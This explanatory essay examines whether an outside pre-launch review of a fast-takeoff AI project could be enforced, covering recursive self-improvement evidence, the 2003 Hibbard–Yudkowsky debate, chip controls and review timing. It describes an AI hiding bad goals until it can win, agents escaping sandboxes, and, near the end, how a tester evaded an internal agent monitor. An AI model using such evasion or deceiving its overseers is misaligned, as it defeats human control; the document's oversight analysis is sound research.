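# Outside examination of a fast-takeoff AI project: who could enforce it, and whether any enforcement is realistic

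## What would it mean to examine a fast-takeoff project before launch?

A fast takeoff, called a "hard takeoff" in older texts, is a rise from roughly human-level artificial intelligence (AI) to systems far beyond it within days, weeks or months. Most people who expect one think it would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then does that research better. This could leave the rest of the world little time to react, so a common proposal is an outside examination, in which people independent of the project inspect it and judge whether it may go ahead. As early as 2003, writers disagreed about whether anyone could force a project to submit to one.

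The idea of runaway improvement goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The weak point in his argument is the word "unquestionably". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) describes two opposing pressures. Each improvement makes AI better at finding the next one, but the next one is also harder to find, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Yudkowsky and his colleagues, who share Good's worry, guessed that the first pressure would win, partly because by the time anyone wrote the software, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies at high speed.

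AI self-improvement can involve a whole research operation, not just a program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres each do part of the work. An examiner of such a project would have to inspect something more like a company's research department than a single piece of software.

### Three kinds of launch

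"Launch" can refer to three events. A developer may start a run, either to train a new model or to have existing models work on their successors. It may also start using a finished model inside the company, or release the model to customers or the public. Here, "internal use" means a developer's own use of an unreleased model, mainly for AI research.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a released model generates user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, while one used only inside the company that developed it does not. Internal use can also be riskier. Companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request. They may also let a model read private code, change experimental code and start training runs, permissions that a customer's chatbot doesn't have.

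Suppose a company finishes training a model, A, in January. A is expensive to run, and the company has no plans to sell it. From February, thousands of copies of A design experiments and write training code. By May this work has produced a much better model, B, which takes over the research, and by July B has helped to produce C. The company wants to sell C, so in August it hands C to outside examiners, who conclude after two months that it is dangerous. The company cancels the sale, but it still has C, which has been working on its own successor since July with access to the company's code and chips. If the examiners were worried about a system slipping out of human control, or about a small group holding a system nobody else can match, their examination began months too late.

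An earlier review has its own drawbacks. Before a training run there is no model to test, only a plan, a quantity of chips and the record of previous models. The natural time for a pre-launch review (an outside examination that must finish before the launch in question) is just before internal use, when there is a model to test but the company has not yet used it in its research. Outsiders also have the least reason to know that anything has happened at this point, and the company in the example would reach it with each of A, B and C. Kwon and Casper add that developers can keep adjusting internal models without the numbered versions that customers expect, so there may be no clear moment when a new model has entered internal use.

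Something close to this order of events has already happened. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three internal models finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had released none of them when the assessment came out, and its staff were already using them for research.

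### What an enforcer has to be able to do

An enforcer here means a body that can find a project, gain access to it and stop it, even if its developers object. It must meet four requirements, each of which depends on the one before.

1. The enforcer has to learn that the project exists. Knowing that a company trains AI models is not enough; the enforcer needs to know that a particular model has gone to work on its successor. Kwon and Casper describe a circle here, since oversight requires information that only oversight could compel.
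2. It has to get access to the models, the training records and the staff, including when the developer would rather keep it out.
3. It has to reach a judgement that is sound enough to act on, and reach it in time, although the project may go on growing while the examiners work.
4. It has to stop the project. For a fast takeoff this means stopping runs and internal use as well as blocking a sale, and making sure that nobody resumes the work elsewhere.

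METR's weeks at Anthropic suggest how much an examiner can do with only a company's consent. Anthropic invited the examiners, so they did not have to find the project themselves. They got more access than outsiders normally have, and they reached a judgement, though with wide error bars. They had no power to stop anything, and Anthropic kept the right to redact what they published. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), company policies determine the access such groups get. The later sections test governments, companies and their auditors, suppliers, employees, and other countries as possible enforcers against the four requirements.

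### How near is a fast takeoff?

How much any of this matters in the short run depends on whether the loop that Good described has started. Until recently the best public evidence was indirect. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of those measurements, compares an older estimate that the horizon doubled every 7 months (3.3 times a year) with a doubling about every 3.5 months (about 10 times a year) among models of 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post of June 2026, gives a doubling time of roughly four months, or about eightfold growth a year. These trends are fast, but they concern what models can do on test tasks and leave open how much of the research AI is actually doing.

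In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude examined how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous), so the figure came from Anthropic's own models. "Leads" corresponds to AL4, at which AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none of it reached AL5. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures a share of tasks, and a model could lead a quarter of them without making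 the whole effort much quicker if the remaining tasks are the slow ones. The Decoder reports, for example, that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

Anthropic's internal safety policy sets a threshold for the speed of AI progress, which it calls "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as two conditions: overall capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research plausibly explains the difference. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic conceded that the true figure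 might plausibly exceed it. In September, the company's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

In an assessment published the same week, METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025 that number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change,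 and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the change. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Perhaps Anthropic's earlier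 scores were too low, or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The largest difficulty is that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind the conclusion.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text, argues that the doubling, if real, implies a far larger change in how fast individual researchers work. Model capability comes from better algorithms and more computing power, and AI has sped up only the algorithms. To double the overall pace, algorithmic progress has to run perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. That progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for their experiments. If the two count equally and the supply of computing power is fixed, output grows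 with the square root of labour, so labour must rise by a factor of 4 to 9. She adds something because ideas get harder to find, and arrives at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff reported about twelvefold in informal polls, but Infobae reports that METR treated those polls as very weak evidence, so the match should not count as strong support for her estimate. If the speed-up goes on compounding, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

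Whether it goes on compounding is the crux, and here the most careful published work points the other way, or did in September. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They express each link in the loop as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. In their baseline model the condition is

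a + (b × c) > 1

where a is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new algorithmic progress, b is the effect of model capability on that rate, and c is the effect of better algorithms on model capability. Below 1 the growth rate falls and the process fizzles out. At exactly 1 growth is steadily exponential. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors a alone is well below 1, so the path through better models has to make up the difference. With the available data, the authors calculate that each one-point rise in the Epoch index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect, since coding agents came into use, is 9%. Compounded over ten points, 15% gives a fourfold gain and 9% gives less than two and a half.

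This does not contradict METR's finding. Anthropic's supply of computing power is still growing, and research can run at double speed on a growing supply even if it could not sustain its own acceleration on a fixed supply. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9% has been rising, and they call the calculation tentative. In a research note that METR (2026) published in July, two of them wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

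*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* raises a more theoretical doubt. It argues that a capable system would have the same reason as people to avoid building something smarter than itself, because it could not be sure that the successor would share its goals. But people are building such systems anyway, and a loop directed by human managers does not depend on what the system would choose, so this reason seems unlikely to do much to slow the kind of process under way at Anthropic.

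The METR assessment has still shifted opinion. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027, while a sceptic quoted in Mother Jones objects that the report "is missing too much". According to Mother Jones, the prevailing view among people who worry about such risks is that it is a few years away rather than a few months. No published measurement shows that a fast takeoff has begun. But AI has probably sped up research at one leading company by a factor that the company itself set as a warning line, and the public evidence is too limited to say how much further the process will go.

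For an examiner, the time each AI generation takes to build the next may matter more than how capable the systems eventually become. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this time the generation time, and shows that capabilities cannot grow towards infinity in a finite period unless it shrinks rapidly towards zero. That makes the most extreme scenarios harder to reach than recent economic models imply, though growth can still be faster than exponential. A shorter generation time would make review harder long before any such extreme. Rodriguez observes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves less time to verify that a model is safe before it starts helping to build the next.

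## Why did early writers doubt that anyone could enforce a review?

In May 2003, when no AI system was close to doing its own research, Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a public mailing list, SL4, about whether a government could make AI projects safe by law. Hibbard was a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small nonprofit that was trying to build a safe AI itself and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. SL4 was about the prospect of AI far beyond human ability, whose arrival people on the list called "the singularity".

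In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) expected the most powerful AI to run on computers costing $5 billion, which only companies and governments could afford. Companies would build AI for profit, and governments for political and military power. Individual researchers might have better intentions, but wealthy organisations would get their ideas by reading them, buying them or, if they were governments, seizing them. Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement, working through elected government, could make these organisations protect everyone's interests. The government would need an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, much as it restrains companies that make dangerous cars or pollute rivers.

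### Six disagreements about what AI is

Yudkowsky replied the next day under the subject line *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was somebody doing it by accident. He thought anyone who tried to build a superhuman AI for a narrow purpose would probably fail to control it, so interest groups would have nothing to fight over. He also thought Hibbard's politics made sense only under six assumptions about AI, all of which he rejected. Hibbard responded to each of the six points on 11 May.

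1. AI is a powerful tool that amplifies its users' short-term goals. Hibbard objected that he had never said "short-term", since understanding long-term effects is a key part of intelligence.
2. An AI's power is proportional to the computing resources behind it, and everyone has access to much the same kind of AI. Hibbard said that efficient algorithms matter too, but that nobody has managed to keep important algorithms secret for long, so powerful organisations would have them.
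3. There is no rapid self-improvement, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, because everyone's technology improves at about the same rate. Hibbard asked where Yudkowsky had got this idea, and pointed to his own book's discussion of how AI would evolve.
4. Anyone can make an AI do anything, and giving it a morality is an easy problem. Hibbard said he had never called it easy.
5. Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. Hibbard replied that they already do this for nuclear power, and that he did not expect it to be simple for AI.
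6. The design involves choices that officials can understand and that society has reason to dispute with the builders, and these disputes matter more than how competent the builders are. Hibbard thought they plainly did matter: an AI built to maximise profit might enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory might kill a great many people.

The third and fifth assumptions matter most for an outside examination. If one project can get far ahead of all the others, an enforcer may get only one chance to stop it. If officials cannot tell a safe design from a dangerous one, access to the project will help them little. Hibbard's comparison with nuclear power is only partly convincing, because nuclear inspectors work from a well-tested theory of what makes a reactor fail, and neither man claimed that AI had a comparable one.

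### Can anyone force a safe design on an unwilling builder?

Yudkowsky did not think anyone could enforce a safety method on someone who opposed it ("No way. Not a chance."). He said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the same guidelines themselves. He expected trouble teaching the method even to people who wanted to learn it.

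Yudkowsky had made the argument at greater length two years earlier in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), where he considered whether a law could require "Friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably benefits people and does not harm them. Some safety rules are easy to check. For example, one nanotechnology guideline asks that a self-replicating device encrypt its own blueprint, so that any copying error scrambles it, and an inspector can see whether the designers have done this. With more effort, an inspector could also check whether an AI had specific design features. But Yudkowsky thought safety also depended on things like whether the programmers had been honest with themselves about their reasons, and he saw no way to verify those.

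He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, code in separate parts that other people can understand and change. Programmers who understand the idea will try to do this anyway, and the law can only push the others into writing code that looks modular. He therefore doubted that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and whose requirements a court could check.

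Outside review by a board of prestigious, elderly scientists had already been proposed, and Yudkowsky responded to that idea too. He argued that such a board would help only if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board. That benefit had to be weighed against the chaos the board might cause by imposing its ideas on all the other projects. He preferred to rely on the tendency of the smartest researchers to have the most advanced projects.

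This last argument is weaker than the one about courts, and Yudkowsky's own views count against it. He believed that enough computing power would let people "brute-force" AI without understanding it, but would not let them brute-force safety. If so, the leading project may be the one with the most hardware, and its lead is little evidence of good judgement. He acknowledged in the same document that large differences in funding could outweigh differences in intelligence. The demand for a guarantee is also very strict. A review that caught only some dangerous projects could still be worth having, at least if the ones it missed did not end in catastrophe.

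### Hibbard's enforceable rule

On 26 May Yudkowsky issued a challenge that, he said, every advocate of AI regulation he had met had failed: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe outcome if the government tried to enforce it. Hibbard answered three days later, warning that he had no experience of regulation or law enforcement and that professionals would have to refine his ideas.

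Hibbard's rule applied to any learning machine, meaning one whose responses to inputs change over time, that can perform at least N mathematical operations a second. Its only initial "reinforcement value", the thing it learns to seek, would have to be human happiness. A separate algorithm, trained by experts in human behaviour, would supply this value by recognising happiness in faces, voices and body language. Hibbard wanted N to be high enough to exclude ordinary computing but low enough to cover any intelligence well above the human level, and guessed that it should be about 10^15. Owners of harmless learning systems that needed more could apply for exemptions. Inspectors would check how they used the systems, and courts would settle disputes.

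He then described two ways to enforce it. In the stricter version, the government would run the only permitted project, like the Manhattan Project, with several competing designs. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design. The project's huge resources would also attract talented designers who might otherwise join an illegal one.

Hibbard proposed finding illegal projects by monitoring chips and people. Although computing chips are everywhere, few factories make them. Manufacturers were already discussing building copyright protection into every chip. Hibbard opposed that plan but thought a similar one could work for AI. Every chip above a certain speed would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on a single, tightly connected problem, and would stop working unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. He set this speed at N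 divided by 1,000 or 10,000. The government could also restrict sales of chips above that speed to inspected computing centres.

Hibbard also expected the police to find informers among the many experts an ambitious AI project needs, because outlaws take bribes and turn on one another in feuds. This would work only if the police were neither corrupt nor lazy, which was one reason he wanted an aggressive public movement behind them.

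In the less strict version, private projects could also get a licence. Inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that a design complied. METR's recent weeks inside Anthropic resembled this arrangement, except that Hibbard's inspectors would have had legal authority. He also suggested treaties with other countries to ban military use of learning machines above the limit. New international bodies, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would coordinate regulation and inspection.

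This outline of an enforcer is fairly complete. Chips and informers would reveal the project, inspectors would have access to it, and the chip certificate would provide a way to stop it. The hard part is judging, after inspection, whether the project should be stopped, and Yudkowsky directed his criticism at this step.

Yudkowsky argued, in an attack quoted in Hibbard's message of 30 May, that a drug could satisfy the happiness rule, and so could "quintillions" of microscopic mannequins with happy expressions. The AI would appear to work well until it had the physical power to replace people with mannequins, or as long as it calculated that it would lose the fight. An inspector who watched its behaviour before then would see nothing wrong. Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent system would learn that happiness involves family, freedom, friends and meaningful work, just as a baby's simple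 liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. This answer does not remove the problem, because a system could understand all this about people and still pursue the signal its builders trained it to seek.

Yudkowsky added that, if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design, which he considered invariably fatal. Hibbard replied that banning reinforcement learning would ensure safety "by eliminating intelligence". If Yudkowsky was right about the design, a government that enforced Hibbard's rule perfectly would have made every large project in the country build the same fatal machine, whereas without any rule at least some of them might have chosen a different design.

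The argument then turned to democracy. Yudkowsky wrote that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Another member of the list, Samantha Atkins, distrusted the general public for similar reasons, and complained that most Americans could not find Iraq on a map. Hibbard saw this as contempt for ordinary people, and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the SIAI.

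### Three wild cards, and what happened to the number

Hibbard named three "wild cards" that could upset his plan. A new technology such as quantum computing might let anyone with $100 million build devices that perform 10^30 operations a second. Novamente, an AI project of the time, might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations a second. Or Saddam Hussein might use his truckloads of $100 bills to buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles, hire brilliant designers and build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan. Hibbard said that no plan could cover every contingency and that any strategy would have to adapt.

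He did not list the ordinary improvement of chips as a fourth, although it has weakened his limit the most. He expected machine intelligence to appear first in a facility like Japan's Earth Simulator, then the fastest supercomputer in the world. Here are his figures beside those for a modern AI chip.

| Machine or limit | Operations a second | Compared with Hibbard's limit |
|---|---|---|
| A single chip in 2001, according to Yudkowsky | 10^9 | one millionth |
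| Human-level AI in the Novamente wild card | 10^11 | one ten-thousandth |
| Chip speed at which controls would begin (N/1,000) | 10^12 | one thousandth |
| Earth Simulator | 4 × 10^13 | one twenty-fifth |
| Hibbard's limit, N | 10^15 | equal |
| One Nvidia H100 chip | about 10^15 | about equal |
| Quantum device in the first wild card | 10^30 | 10^15 times |

The H100 went on sale in 2022, and newer chips are faster. Its speed figure is for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI work, while the Earth Simulator's is for more precise 64-bit arithmetic, so the two are not strictly comparable. But even in 64-bit arithmetic, a single H100 is roughly as fast as the whole Earth Simulator.

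One chip now reaches 10^15 operations a second, the limit that Hibbard meant for the largest machines in the world. It is about 1,000 times as fast as the chips he wanted to keep off the open market. He thought 10^12 operations a second would be plenty for anyone outside a central facility. A regulator who kept his limit would have to inspect universities and small firms with a single server, and raising it to follow the industry would abandon the original reason for it, a guess about how much calculation human-level intelligence needs. A limit on speed also doesn't limit total computation. A machine that stays just under 10^15 operations a second completes about 3 × 10^22 of them in a year, and a developer could run it for longer.

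Hibbard expected AI to come from wealthy institutions with enormous facilities and large staffs, which are hard to hide. Anthropic and its main competitors fit that description, so this prediction has held up much better than his number. An enforcer today would have little trouble finding the companies, but it would still have to learn which of their models had started working on a successor.

### Does a fast takeoff leave time for a review?

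Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also wrote to the list, thought the two men were really disagreeing about how fast AI would advance. In a message of 23 May, which Hibbard quotes, he wrote that government regulation and careful peer review are "potentially relevant" if AI approaches human level and beyond gradually, but would not be available if a radical insight in design sets off rapid self-improvement in one system. He thought Hibbard was writing about the gradual case and the SIAI mainly about the sudden one. Goertzel himself expected something in between, a "semi-hard" takeoff, and did not find it very reassuring.

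Hibbard largely accepted this. He wrote that there was no point in worrying about regulation if the singularity came too quickly for the public and government to act once they realised what was happening. But he expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. Systems at the time could not connect words to experience, and would need much faster computers to do so. Even then, a superhuman machine would need a great deal of experience to develop good judgement, as people do.

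His plan also needed those years for political reasons. He thought regulation would be counterproductive in 2003, when nobody had built anything close to real intelligence, but that voters would demand it once machines began to surprise them. In a fast takeoff, machines might become dangerous almost as soon as they began to surprise voters, and the agency, the inspectors and the chip controls would not yet exist.

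Still, Goertzel's point does not rule out a review before launch. If the law and the examiners are already in place, the review can be finished before the takeoff begins, however fast the takeoff is. But a fast takeoff makes it much harder to know which launch needs the review, and leaves little chance to correct a wrong verdict. The sudden insight that Goertzel described might come to a small group that nobody was watching. The process under way at Anthropic involves thousands of chips and a large staff over many months, which gives an enforcer more to notice, even if it later becomes very fast.

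Hibbard also addressed the worry that regulation would slow down honest projects and let a dishonest one win. He replied that an outlaw project would be slowed down too, because it would have to hide its computers, designers and network connections. A government project could also draw on far more resources than an outlaw. The United States then had an economy of about $10 trillion and a federal budget of $2.3 trillion, and he could imagine a safe-AI project on that scale once voters were frightened. He was less confident about countries that refused to regulate, which he called "a disturbing problem". He hoped that non-democracies were gradually disappearing and that democracies, being richer, would develop advanced AI first, but this is a weak defence against a single country that refuses to cooperate.

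### How many people have to cooperate?

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies for reducing such risks by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because one defector or a small group can defeat it with catastrophic results. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the world's governments. A local strategy needs only one group with the will, talent and money to complete a particular task.

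Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies, which need everyone to cooperate, hopeless. Majoritarian strategies, which need most people to cooperate, sometimes succeed but usually take decades, and he thought it vastly easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to change world politics. He favoured a local strategy for AI, making sure that the first AI to pass a critical threshold, such as self-sustaining improvement, was Friendly. He admitted that this was technically very difficult, since somebody would have to succeed at the first attempt.

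The choice depended on whether a single bad AI could cause a global catastrophe. If it could not, Yudkowsky accepted that a majority of safe AIs might be enough to contain the rest, and that legislation could help bring about such a majority. Governments might, for example, require researchers to publish their safety strategies or penalise those whose AI caused damage. He conceded this to Hibbard only for a world without sharp jumps in intelligence.

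In Yudkowsky's scheme, a pre-launch review is partly a majority strategy and partly a unanimous one. A majority can pass the law and pay the inspectors. But if a fast takeoff is possible, the review protects people only if every project capable of one submits to it, because a project that skips it may be the one that takes off. Yudkowsky thought strategies that required unanimous cooperation were hopeless.

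That verdict may be too harsh, because "everyone" here means everyone able to launch such a project. If five companies have enough chips, an enforcer has to watch only those five. Hibbard's chip controls were meant to keep that number small. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected it to grow, because better hardware would put AI within reach of countries that ignored a ban, then of factions, and eventually of "a lone hacker in a basement". If he was right, a review can work only for a limited period, and its value depends on what people do in that time. Hibbard took a similar view, since he wanted enforcement only until safe superhuman AI could take over the task.

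Hibbard also had a good reply to the local strategy, in which one group builds a safe AI first. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he doubted that a small nonprofit would beat Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. Even if it did, he expected the government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977, after which the government suppressed his work. In a May 2006 message, *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard asked how Yudkowsky's safe design would bind other builders without government action, unless the SIAI meant to take over the world before governments could react. A group that builds a safe AI first must still stop others from building an unsafe one, so it faces the same enforcement problem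 unless its AI is powerful enough to solve it.

### Which doubts depend on speed?

Some of these doubts are much weaker if progress is slow, including Goertzel's objection and Yudkowsky's case for relying on a single successful group. If several years pass between the first clear warning and the point of no return, a government can set up an agency after the public becomes alarmed. Inspectors can learn from their early mistakes, and a single project that evades them need not determine the outcome.

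His doubts about judgement apply at any speed. An inspector who cannot tell a safe design from one that only looks safe will make the same error in a project that takes ten years. Congress can require the wrong design even when it has plenty of time to decide. Better algorithms can undermine a limit on hardware even if they arrive slowly, and a country that rejects the rules is still not bound by them. More time makes these problems easier to work on but doesn't solve them.

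Yudkowsky later supported restrictions that he had once dismissed. In 2001 he wrote that anyone who claimed to be able to turn the whole planet away from computing should first, as a test, rid it of nuclear weapons. In 2023, in *Time*, he called for an international ban on large AI training runs, with a ceiling on computing power that would fall as training methods improved. The falling ceiling deals with part of Hibbard's second wild card, because it accounts for AI that needs less hardware. A review that can approve a project needs examiners who can recognise a safe one, and in 2003 Yudkowsky did not believe that any government had them. A ban avoids this objection, because inspectors need only measure how much computing power a project uses, but it requires almost worldwide cooperation, which present treaty proposals try to secure.

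## Could outside examiners reach a sound verdict in time?

Unlike inspectors who enforce a ban, examiners who can approve a project have to judge whether it is safe, and they have to finish before the project changes too much for their verdict to apply. The time limit is easier to work out than the safety judgment because it is mostly arithmetic.

### How far does a project move during a review?

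Suppose some measure of a project's capability doubles every d days, and a review takes T days. If work continues during the review, the project's best system at the end scores 2^(T/d) times as high on that measure as the one the examiners received at the start.

| Length of review | Doubling every 120 days | Doubling every 30 days | Doubling every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 1.04 times | 1.15 times | 1.8 times |
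| 30 days | 1.19 times | 2 times | about 20 times |
| 77 days | 1.6 times | 5.9 times | about 2,000 times |
| 90 days | 1.7 times | 8 times | about 7,400 times |

Anthropic puts the doubling time for the length of task AI can complete at four months, or about 120 days. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked on site at OpenAI for six days in the summer of 2026. The US federal review lasts 30 days, and METR spent eleven weeks, or 77 days, at Anthropic.

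The same formula gives the maximum length of a useful review. If examiners want the project's capability to grow by no more than 25% during their review, they have about 39 days when capability doubles every 120 days, about 10 days when it doubles every 30 days, and just over 2 days when it doubles every 7 days.

These figures assume a constant doubling time, but in a real takeoff it would probably shrink during the review. If the first doubling takes 30 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a 90-day review allows about 10.5-fold growth instead of 8-fold. A model that can do tasks twice as long is also not necessarily twice as dangerous, and nobody knows what a 7,400-fold increase would look like in practice.

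The examiners work on a saved copy, so if internal work continues, their verdict may concern a model that the company has already replaced. Stopping work keeps the verdict current, but somebody has to verify the stop, and rivals gain ground in the meantime. Suppose two companies are equally capable and each doubles its capability every 30 days. If one stops for 30 days while the other continues, it ends up half as capable as its rival. After a 90-day stop, it is an eighth as capable. A company with a two-month lead would lose it after two 30-day stops.

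The stops would also be frequent. Anthropic finished three models between July and October 2026. If each had required a 30-day review before internal use, and the reviews had not overlapped, they would have taken up about three of those four months.

A less disruptive arrangement is to let a company keep using its last approved model while examiners study the new one. Research would continue at the old model's pace, so the company would lose only the extra speed the new model offers. Somebody would still have to check which model the company was using for research.

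### How fast might a takeoff run?

At the current pace, growth during a 30-day review is 19%, which is unlikely to make the examiners' findings worthless. The delay would become a severe problem if the doubling time fell to about a month.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, gives the most direct estimate on this question. It considers what happens once AI can do all AI research, and counts only the progress that comes from better software. Its guess is that there is about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years' worth into the same time.

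If capability has recently doubled every 120 days, it would double about every 40 days with three years of progress in one year, and every 12 days with ten years in one. During a 30-day review, capability would grow by a factor of 1.7 in the first case and 5.7 in the second. During a 90-day review, it would grow by a factor of nearly 5 in the first case and about 180 in the second. These rates are averages over the year, so growth would be faster at its peak.

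The inputs to this estimate are uncertain. One is how much AI software can improve before it reaches a limit. To estimate this, one author asked various people how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain, then had others review their guesses. He later agreed with a critic that the paper should have used a much wider range, which would raise the estimated probability of "really dramatic intelligence explosions".

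Other forecasts differ. In a 2023 model, Tom Davidson, who also worked on the Forethought paper, estimated a median of about three years between AI that could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. The *AI 2027* scenario has about nine months between AI that outperforms the best human programmers and superintelligence. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), however, cites the AI researcher François Chollet among critics who expect diminishing returns or more basic constraints to prevent an intelligence explosion. The tentative calculation by Cunningham and colleagues also points against one.

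Nobody has good enough evidence to choose between these forecasts. Under the slower ones, a review that takes a month or two could keep up with development. Under the faster ones, examiners who start only when a model is finished would be too late unless somebody stopped the work.

### Examining the company as well as the model

Examiners could study things that change more slowly than the models do, such as how a company monitors its AI agents, what it lets them access and how it trains them. A finding that nobody monitors a certain kind of activity may still hold when the next model arrives. Examiners have to be inside the company to learn such things.

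Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, set out how this could work. Most outside testing so far has gone through an application programming interface (API), a connection through which testers send a model requests and read its answers. This shows what the model can do, but very little about how the company uses it. An embedded assessor, by contrast, works inside the company, usually in its offices, with about the same access as the employees who assess its risks or lead its alignment research. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.)

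The paper recommends that assessors examine at least three things:

- **Monitoring of internal agents.** Assessors would check how much of the agents' activity the company's automated monitors cover, how reliably they flag harmful behaviour, and whether anyone reviews the flags in time to prevent harm.
- **Security controls and permissions.** They would test whether agents can escape from the closed environments, or sandboxes, in which they run. They would also check whether agents can obtain passwords, data or computing power that their tasks don't need.
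- **Alignment.** They would test versions of a model saved at different points in its training, sample the training tasks for ones that reward bad behaviour, and judge whether current safety methods will work on more capable models.

Examiners would combine direct tests of the company's systems with interviews and internal records, because each source can expose gaps in the others. For example, documents might describe a monitor as reliable while the engineer who maintains it knows that it misses something.

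The third item is the most relevant to a fast takeoff because it would give the verdict some bearing on models that do not exist yet. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors interview technical staff about whether current methods will still be reliable in three, six and twelve months, and whether replacements will be ready if not. Assessors could also compare how quickly AI is improving at alignment research and at making models more capable. If AI speeds up only the capability work, each new generation is harder to make safe. This part of the verdict would depend heavily on the staff's own forecasts, though.

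In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. The system did not cover subagents, the helpers an agent starts to do part of its task. It also covered only traffic it recognised as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing one setting could disguise that traffic. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Simple attempts to trick the monitors also worked reliably. Anthropic fixed the subagent bug within 24 hours of METR finding it.

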